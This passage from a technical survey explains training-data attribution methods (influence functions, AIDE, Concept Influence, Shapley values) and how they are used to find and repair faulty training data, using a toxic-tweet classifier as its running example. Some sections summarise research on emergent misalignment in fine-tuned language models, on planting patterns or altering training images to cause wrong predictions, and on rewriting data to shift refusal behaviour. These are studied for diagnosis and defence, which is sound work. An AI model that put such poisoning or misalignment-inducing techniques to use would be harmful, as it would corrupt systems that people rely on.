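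Ranking each example separately makes repetition likely, because two copies of a tweet have the same score. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* chooses a set of examples by how much uncertainty about the query they remove together. It represents the query and each training example by a compressed gradient of the model's output, and first picks the example with the largest squared dot product with the query. It then subtracts from the query the part that this example already explains, and searches again with what remains:

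$$r = \phi_q - \Phi^{\top}(\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\Phi\,\phi_q$$

Here $\phi_q$ is the query's vector, $\Phi$ contains the vectors of the examples chosen so far, and $\sigma^2$ is a setting for how noisy the labels are.

Suppose the query's vector is (3, 2), two almost identical tweets both have the vector (1, 0), and a third tweet has (0, 1). The dot products are 3, 3 and 2, so an ordinary ranking puts the two copies first. The new method also starts with one of the copies. If the noise setting $\sigma^2$ is 1, the remaining query is then (1.5, 2), so the second copy scores 1.5, the third tweet scores 2, and the method picks the third tweet next. If $\sigma^2$ is 10, the remaining query is about (2.73, 2), and the method picks the second copy instead. When $\sigma^2$ is high enough, the method gives the same order as an ordinary ranking, so a developer who wants variety has to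 check this setting.

The best evidence that these sets contain less repetition comes from training on them. A network trained on 500 images, 1% of a standard image dataset, reached 35.3% accuracy when the method chose the images, 30.8% when they were random and 23.2% when they were the ones EK-FAC ranked highest. Much of EK-FAC's shortfall came from choosing too many images from some classes and too few from others. In another test, the researchers planted small patterns that caused images to get the wrong label, then checked how many of the 50 responsible training images were in each method's top 50. The version suited to fast search found 97.4%, compared with 5.8% for EK-FAC. Ordinary embedding similarity found 98.5%, so variety gave no advantage in this test.

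The paper's experiments didn't include human readers. Squaring the dot product removes its sign, which would confuse readers because they couldn't tell whether a tweet supported or opposed the prediction. The developer would need to compute ordinary influence scores for the chosen tweets before reading them.

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, make the difference between supporting and opposing examples part of the explanation. They sort the influential examples by whether they supported the prediction and by whether their label matches it. If exclamation marks caused the error on "yo! that's sick", the developer might see four lists like these:

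| Effect on the label "toxic" | Label of the training tweet | What the list might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Toxic | Rude tweets with exclamation marks |
| Supports | Non-toxic | Friendly tweets without exclamation marks |
| Opposes | Non-toxic | Friendly tweets with exclamation marks |
| Opposes | Toxic | Rude tweets without exclamation marks |

A reader who saw only the first list could think the rudeness caused the prediction. The third list makes exclamation marks the more likely cause, because its tweets are friendly and still influenced the prediction. Real lists are less clear, and toxic tweets that opposed the prediction may also contain exclamation marks. *AIDE* shows all four lists only for a wrong prediction. For a correct prediction it shows the supporting examples, and for an ambiguous one it shows supporting examples with the same label and opposing examples with the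 other label.

Within each list, the method discards examples with ordinary influence scores and then looks for the set $E$ that maximises

$$\sum_{z \in E}\big(\alpha\,|I(z,q)| + \beta\,P(z,q)\big) + \gamma\,D(E)$$

$I$ is influence, $P$ is the similarity between the example's embedding and the query's, and $D$ is one minus the average similarity between the chosen examples. Nematov and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, $\beta$ to 0.8 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, so among the influential examples, similarity to the query has four times the weight of influence. This weighting keeps out irrelevant outliers, but also examples that affected the prediction despite looking nothing like the query, such as the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's model recognise a fish.

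In one case, a model mistook a picture of a fish for a dog. The supporting pictures of dogs and the opposing pictures of fish all included people, while the supporting pictures of fish did not. The researchers concluded that the model associated people with dogs, and they found other misclassified pictures of fish with people in them. The diagnosis is plausible, but they didn't test it by editing the people out of any picture.

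They also planted rules in a set of text messages, such as labelling short questions as spam, and measured what share of the supporting examples followed the rule. For short questions, the share was 88% with *AIDE* and 52% with ordinary influence functions. For the other two rules, the difference was about five percentage points. RelatIF, which reduces the scores of outliers, did much worse, at 22% to 59%. It treats rule-following messages with unusual labels as outliers, so a method that makes most lists more readable can remove the examples that explain an odd prediction.

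All 33 volunteers in a survey agreed that the contrast between lists helped them understand the predictions. For the wrong prediction, 88% of the more experienced participants and 67% of the others said the explanation helped. But participants saw no other method and didn't have to find a fault. Four lists also take longer to read than one, though the developers who chose ten examples in Nguyen and colleagues' survey might not mind the extra reading. The method has so far worked only with two labels.

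A varied list always hides how common each kind of example is. If forty tweets resemble "shut up!" and one unusual tweet has a similar score, the list may show one of each, making them look equally important. The developer can find out how common each kind is by counting the influential tweets that closely resemble each one on the list. She should read a few of them to check that they really are the same, and test the effect of removing all forty, not just the one on the list.

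### Asking about a trait instead of a single output

A developer may want to know why a language model gives harmful advice in general, not why it wrote one particular sentence. An ordinary influence score depends on the exact words of the query, so it can favour training examples that merely share those words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query's loss with a measure of a trait, such as a tendency to give harmful advice. The measure uses a direction $v$ in the model's internal representation, along which texts that show the trait differ from texts that don't. The strength of the trait in a text $x$ is the dot product $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the model's representation of the text at one layer.

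The rest follows from the influence formula. Removing a training example $z$ shifts the parameters by about $\tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, and the gradient of $f_v$ converts this shift into a change in the trait. If the example taught the trait, removing it makes the trait weaker. Adding a minus sign gives such examples a positive score:

$$C(z) = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f_v(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

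Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, so anyone using their method should first check the direction of the scores on an example whose effect is obvious. The formula still needs a query $q$, because the gradient of $f_v$ depends on the text the model is processing. They average over several responses that show the trait, which reduces the influence of any one wording.

The score takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence score, so the researchers simplify it in steps. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_v$ is $J_q^{\top}v$ and the gradient of the training loss is $J_z^{\top}g_z$. Here $J$ describes how the representation changes with the parameters, and $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation. Assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction removes the Hessian:

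$$C(z) \;\propto\; -\,v^{\top}J_q J_z^{\top} g_z \;\approx\; -\,v^{\top}g_z$$

The second step treats $J_q J_z^{\top}$ as the identity matrix, which ignores how differently the parameters affect the two texts. The remaining term measures whether moving the representation towards the trait would lower the loss on the training example. The researchers approximate this term by comparing the training response $y$ with the model's own response $y'$, giving the projection difference, $v \cdot [a(x,y) - a(x,y')]$. The simplest version, the vector filter, drops the model's own response and scores the example by $v \cdot a(x,y)$.

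Leaving the model's own response out of the score can change the ranking. Suppose one training response has a trait strength of 5, where the model's own response would have had 4.8. Another has a strength of 3, where the model's own response would have had 0. The vector filter ranks the first higher. The projection difference scores them 0.2 and 3, so it ranks the second higher, and the model has more to learn from that one.

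The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples. The figures for the first two leave out the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

### Testing the trait scores by filtering the data

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was normal answers. They ranked the examples with each method, removed either the highest- or the lowest-scoring ones, and trained again. Another language model then graded how "evil" the new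 model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the grade substantially in every case, and Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the grade rose from near 1 with all the data to about ten times that with only the selected examples.

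The methods that needed less compute worked well on opinions and medical advice, where harmful answers look harmful. On the maths problems, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't sound evil, so a method that looks for evil-sounding text has little to detect, even if training on wrong sums makes the model worse. When the researchers measured flattery instead of evil, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice.

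They also filtered real conversations, about 2% to 3% of them toxic, to fine-tune the older Qwen2-7B. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil grade from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil grade of 0.8. The vector filter was both the fastest method and the best here, though all the grades are at the very bottom of a 100-point scale and come from a single automatic judge.

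The main risk is that a reader will see only examples related to the chosen direction. A developer who asks about evil may never see that the model's real problem is bad arithmetic. She should also look at the top examples from an ordinary influence function. The two rankings usually correlated only moderately in these experiments, at about 0.37 to 0.45, so she would find many examples in the second list that the first leaves out.

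### Grouping examples by what they have in common

Once every example has a score, software can add up the scores of examples that share a feature and show the reader a list of features. Kowal and colleagues find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal representation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) reports that the nonzero numbers often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a specific word, a grammatical structure or a topic. Each example is grouped under every feature that is active in it, so it can belong to many groups.

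The researchers tried this on a model fine-tuned on biased opinions. Asked about revenge, the model had recommended an illegal weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups of training examples had labels such as "legal terms", "tax relief" and "culinary experiences". With Concept Influence, the top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all their influence came from the biased half of the data. Concept Influence scores measure a change in the trait, while ordinary influence scores measure a change in the loss, so the ratio the researchers note between the top groups' scores, almost 2,000 to 1, means little.

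They also removed whole groups and retrained the model. Concept Influence again changed the evil grade more than ordinary influence did, which shows that the groups contain useful information. However, the most influential 20% of features covered 70% of the training examples, so a short list of labels can stand for most of the dataset, and a developer who removed all of those groups would have only 30% of the examples left.

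The labels can also mislead because the sparse autoencoder came from a different language model, Google's Gemma 3, so the groups reflect how Gemma represents the text. If the fine-tuned model learned from a pattern that Gemma doesn't represent separately, no group will correspond to it. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) instead trains a new sparse autoencoder on the responses under study, which came from a reinforcement-learning run, and compares the features of responses with positive influence to those of responses with negative influence.

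A developer who uses such groups should read a few random examples from each important group, as well as the highest-scoring ones. If the label is "legal terms" and half the examples have nothing to do with law, she shouldn't rely on the label. A single example with a huge score can also put a whole group at the top, so she should check how the group's total changes without it. She should also read some influential examples from outside the top groups, since the summary leaves them out.

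## Using retrieved examples to find and repair faulty training data

Once the developer knows which tweets influenced the error and has some idea of what they share, she has to decide what to change. Some of the tweets may be mislabeled. Or the labels may all be right, but the training data may differ from the tweets the classifier is used on. Or the data may contain an artifact, such as the exclamation marks. The retrieved examples look different in each case, and each fault needs a different repair.

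### Wrong labels and self-influence

Wrong labels are usually the easiest fault to recognise. If they caused the error, the training tweets that most supported the label "toxic" should include friendly ones labelled toxic. The developer can see that mistake without working out which words affected the prediction.

She can also search for wrong labels without starting from a prediction. Self-influence is an example's influence score on itself. It estimates how much the model's loss on the example would rise if she removed it from training:

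$$\text{self}(z) = \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(z, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Other training examples usually support a correct label, so the model would still predict it if the example carrying that label were removed. A mislabeled example has little such support, and Zhu and Cangelosi describe the model as bending to fit it, which gives the example a high self-influence.

In the four-label model from earlier, the labels are 1, 2, 3 and 10 and the prediction is 4. Self-influence is $\tfrac{1}{4}(4-y)^2$, which gives 2.25, 1, 0.25 and 9. If the 10 is a typing error for 1, ranking by self-influence puts it first. Ranking by ordinary loss does too, because the loss in this model is twice the self-influence. Loss is much easier to compute, so self-influence is worth computing only if it gives a better ranking.

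In a model with more parameters, the two orders can differ. For logistic regression, leaving out the factor $1/n$, self-influence is

$$(1-p)^2 \; x^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label and $x$ lists the example's features. The second factor is large for an email with unusual words, because few other emails affect the weights on those words. Suppose email A has $p = 0.4$ and a second factor of 1, while email B has $p = 0.6$ and a second factor of 5. A has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.51. B has the higher self-influence, 0.80 against 0.36. B could be a mislabelled email that the model has partly memorised by its unusual words, which a check of the highest losses would reach late. It could also be a correctly labelled email that happens to be unusual.

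### How many wrong labels a check finds

Koh and Liang compared checking training examples by self-influence with checking them by loss on a spam detection task. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects any flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, checking by self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than checking by highest loss first or in random order. They plotted the results as curves without stating percentages, so the exact advantage over loss isn't reported.

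Suppose the developer has 10,000 tweets, 1,000 of them mislabelled, and time to check 2,000. She would find about 200 wrong labels by checking at random, and all 1,000 if she could check the mislabelled tweets first. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with less than 1% false positives. If those rates held for her tweets, the method would flag about 900 wrong labels and at most 90 correct ones. By checking only those 990 or so tweets, she would find more than four times as many errors as by checking 2,000 at random.

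Those rates probably wouldn't hold for tweets. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still had higher scores on average, but the scores separated them from correct ones much less clearly. The paper suggests that the likely reasons are limited training data, a more complex model, and a Hessian computed for only the last layer. Tweets are also harder to classify than handwritten digits, and reasonable people disagree about which ones are toxic.

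The choice of method matters less than the choice of dataset, at least for handwritten digits. *f-INE* (2025) introduces a method that treats influence as a statistical test to account for the randomness of training. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, the method found the wrong labels about as well as TracIn, doing 0.05% better. On average, it did 3.83% better than influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK.

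For text, *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) got better results with the Shapley value, which averages an example's effect over training sets of every size. This helps when wrong labels come in pairs. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a mislabelled tweet, and accuracy falls from 90% to 70% whether one or both are present. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The Shapley value averages that zero with the 20-point drop each copy causes when the other is absent, so each copy's contribution is −10 percentage points.

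Computing Shapley values exactly would require retraining the model too many times to be feasible, so Wang and colleagues sampled training sets and replaced the retraining with a quicker calculation. They flipped 10% of the labels in four text datasets and trained two language models on each. In seven of the eight experiments, checking examples in order from the lowest Shapley value to the highest found the wrong labels earlier than checking them in the order given by influence functions, TracIn or representer points.

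A low score still doesn't prove that a label is wrong. One film review in the study begins "it's not going to be everyone's bag of popcorn" and goes on to praise the film. Its positive label is right, but its Shapley value was negative in all five training sets the researchers sampled, probably because its wording is ambiguous. The developer should read each flagged tweet before changing it. If she deleted them all automatically, she could remove correctly labelled tweets in African American Vernacular English just because the training set has few of them, and make the original problem worse.

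All of these tests used random label errors, which are the easiest kind to find. Real errors often follow a pattern. If one annotator labelled every tweet containing "sick" as toxic, the model would still learn the error from the other tweets after any one of them was removed, so its loss on the removed tweet would barely change. Self-influence could then be low for all of the mislabelled tweets.

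*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) found that influence scores have limits even for random errors. It compared self-influence with three scores based on an example's influence on a separate validation set, using TracIn for all four. Self-influence was best at finding random label errors, but was effective only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. The paper cites estimates that 8% to 20% of labels in real datasets are wrong, so a fairly clean dataset may fall below 10%. One of the other scores added up an example's influence over the validation set, so a training example that helped one prediction and harmed another equally would score zero.

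None of the four scores could find anomalies, which included corrupted images, images from a different dataset, and examples of a class the researchers had made rare. A developer who checks only self-influence could therefore miss a group that is almost absent from the training data.

### A mismatch between training and use

Koh and Liang's model of hospital readmissions had this kind of fault because they had removed all but one of the children who had not been readmitted from the training data. That left four children, and for one child the model got wrong, these four had much larger influence scores than the other training examples. The child who had not been readmitted strongly pushed the model toward the correct prediction, while the other three strongly pushed it away.

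All four records were accurate, so checking them for mistakes would not reveal that the proportions were wrong. The removal had raised the proportion of returning children from 12.5% to 75%, so the model learned that children usually return.

A developer could reach this conclusion by noticing that a handful of examples had far larger scores than the rest and that these examples belonged to an obvious group. The large scores suggest that the model had very little else to learn from for this kind of patient. She could then compare the group's share of the training records with its share of the patients the model is used on.

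The labels here are right, so relabeling wouldn't help. Deleting the three harmful records would probably fix the wrong prediction, but it would leave only one child, who never returned, and the model might then miss the children who do. The training data needs records of more children. Koh and Liang diagnosed the fault but didn't test a repair, though putting back the records they had removed would undo it.

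Mismatches that affect a larger group are harder to find because influence estimates work well only for small changes in the data. Koh and Liang describe questions about larger groups, such as how all the patients from one hospital affect a model, as an open problem for their method.

### An artifact that the researchers already suspected

When an artifact causes an error, the retrieved examples usually have correct labels and may seem unrelated to the query. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The model correctly answered yes for one query, which paired "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with "The secretary encouraged the manager."

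The training pair that most supported this answer was "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. Another was "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price." In both pairs, as in the query, the two sentences share many words, but neither pair mentions managers or shows how the passive voice works. The model may have answered yes because of the shared words, without working out who encouraged whom.

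Han and colleagues then measured this pattern over the whole training set. For each query, they compared every training pair's influence score, $s$, with the share of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first. They fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{overlap} \approx a\,s^2 + b\,s + c$$

If word overlap matters to the prediction, it should be high both among the pairs that most supported the answer and among those that most opposed it, so the curve bends upwards at both ends and $a$ is positive. If overlap doesn't matter, $a$ should be about zero.

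| Queries | Coefficient $a$ for word overlap, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| Test pairs with complete overlap, model answered yes | 3.28 |
| Test pairs with complete overlap, model answered no | 3.30 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.65 |

The first two rows are almost the same, so the overlap seems to have affected the model's prediction even when that prediction was no. The researchers also added "not" to the second sentence of some pairs. The coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53, while that for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. The method can therefore compare two suspected artifacts in the same prediction.

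The researchers knew what to look for because earlier work had already proposed that such models rely on word overlap, and had built the test pairs to expose it. Someone who had never heard of the problem might have read "Inverse price caps" without noticing anything wrong. The curve doesn't remove this difficulty, because plotting it requires a number for the suspected feature in every training example.

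Han and colleagues also warn that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it. They did check that the examples mattered by removing the 10% that most supported a prediction and retraining. This lowered the model's confidence by 11.6 percentage points on average over five seeds, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference. Testing whether the model used the shared words would require rewording some influential pairs to share fewer words while keeping their meaning, then retraining.

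### Five ways to change the data

The developer can delete an example, correct its label, change its weight, rewrite its text, or add new examples. The four-label model shows how these repairs differ. Suppose again that the 10 should have been a 1. The query's target is 2, and its loss before any repair is 2.

| Repair | New prediction | Loss on the query |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 10 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
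| Correct the 10 to 1 | 1.75 | 0.03 |
| Halve the weight of the 10 | 3.14 | 0.65 |
| Add two more examples labelled 2 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

This model has no input text, so rewriting an example would be the same as changing its label. Deletion gives the lowest loss on this query, although correcting the label gives the more accurate dataset. One query can't show which repair is best, because a repair can lower the loss on that query by chance.

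An influence function can also estimate the effect of replacing an example $z$ with a changed version $z'$:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \big[\nabla L(z, \theta) - \nabla L(z', \theta)\big]$$

The first term is the effect of removing the old version, and the second is the effect of adding the new one. If the new version pushes the model in the opposite direction from the old one, the two effects add up, so replacing an example can have a larger effect than deleting it.

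Koh and Liang showed that altering a single training example can cause errors. They changed the pixels of training images too slightly for a person to notice, then retrained the top layer of their classifier of dogs and fish. They targeted each test image separately. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to reverse the prediction on 57% of the test images that the model had classified correctly, and altering ten reversed all but one.

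### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of repairs on language models. The researchers wanted to change how often a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used four open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B), and the training data was 64,000 instructions with responses.

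For each model, they used EK-FAC to score every training example by its influence on 300 suitable refusals. They selected the 1,600 examples that should most encourage refusal and the 1,600 that should most discourage it. Each set was 2.5% of the data. In one of the discouraging examples, the prompt asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response confidently compared them.

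The researchers then trained each model again from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after one of these changes to a selected group:

- **Deletion.** They removed the examples.
- **Upweighting.** They doubled the weight of the examples in the loss.
- **Rewriting.** They kept each instruction but replaced its response, either with a statement that the model couldn't answer or with one that agreed to help.

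The researchers made the same changes to random examples as a control. Deletion and upweighting did not reliably work better on the selected examples than on random ones, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting moved all four models in the intended direction. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after the researchers rewrote responses to say that the model couldn't answer.

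| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Encouraging examples rewritten | Discouraging examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples chosen by influence score had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones. On OLMo2-1B, influence scores also worked better than TRAK, gradient similarity or choosing the examples with the highest loss. Rewriting more examples generally produced a larger change, while deleting or upweighting more of them had no consistent effect.

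Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. With the original data, the model's scores on five tests of harmful requests averaged 80.5%, where a higher score means a safer model.

| Change | Examples that should encourage refusal | Examples that should discourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to refuse | 84.9% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
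| Rewrite to comply | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Double the weight | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Delete | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.2% |

The influence scores did not predict the effects of reweighting. Doubling the weight of the encouraging examples didn't raise the score, and neither did deleting the discouraging ones. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but the choice of examples didn't always matter. Rewriting random examples to comply did as much damage, on average, as rewriting the discouraging ones.

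Deletion probably did so little because thousands of other examples taught the same behaviour. It can work when faulty examples make up much of the data, as in Kowal and colleagues' filtering experiments, where half of each dataset was bad. Deleting a few tweets out of thousands is likely to help the developer less, even if the tweets' scores are accurate.

Rewriting is also less suited to repair than these results suggest. Luo and colleagues replaced responses with stock phrases whether or not the original response was wrong. This is a good test of how strongly an example can affect a model, but a developer who did the same would put refusals after questions the model could answer. To repair the data, she should replace only the faulty responses, and with correct answers. Rewriting also suits behaviours with an obvious opposite, such as answering and declining. It's less clear what to write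 if the model is bad at geometry.

The study didn't test adding data, and it mentions corrected labels only when describing earlier work on classifiers, so there is no equally direct evidence on whether new friendly tweets would fix the developer's classifier better than rewritten ones. New tweets still seem the better first choice for an artifact or a mismatch, because the data lacks examples that contradict the wrong pattern. If the labels are wrong, correcting them removes the error and keeps the tweets.

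### When to stop

After each repair, the developer should retrain the classifier with several seeds. She tests it first on the original tweet, "yo! that's sick", and then on perhaps 100 other friendly tweets with exclamation marks that she did not add to the training data. If the classifier gets the original right but still fails on the others, it has probably learned something about that one tweet, and the cause of the error remains.

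She also has to check that the repair made nothing else worse, starting with the opposite error. A classifier that has learned to ignore exclamation marks should still recognise rude tweets that contain them. Luo and colleagues' models showed this kind of side effect. With the discouraging examples rewritten, Qwen3.5-2B declined more of the unanswerable questions, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 75% to 64%, a decline that testing only on unanswerable questions would have missed.

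A test of side effects also needs a control. Rewriting the influential examples in the same way lowered OLMo2-1B's score on school maths problems from 38.7% to 36.2%, but rewriting random examples as refusals lowered it to 35.5%. The drop came from adding refusals to the training data, so choosing different examples wouldn't have avoided it.

Knowing what each test measures also helps. When Luo and colleagues rewrote examples to refuse harmful requests, the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to as low as 0.252. Rewriting the same examples to comply also lowered the score to 0.252, so the score must depend on something besides excessive refusal, which is how they interpreted the first drop. The developer should read some of the new errors before deciding what caused them.

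She can stop when the original error and most of the similar ones are gone in every run, and no other result has fallen by more than it normally varies between seeds. If the similar errors remain, her diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and she should return to the retrieved examples before changing more data. After several rounds, she may have fitted the repair to her 100 test tweets, so she should keep a second test set and use it only once, before releasing the classifier.
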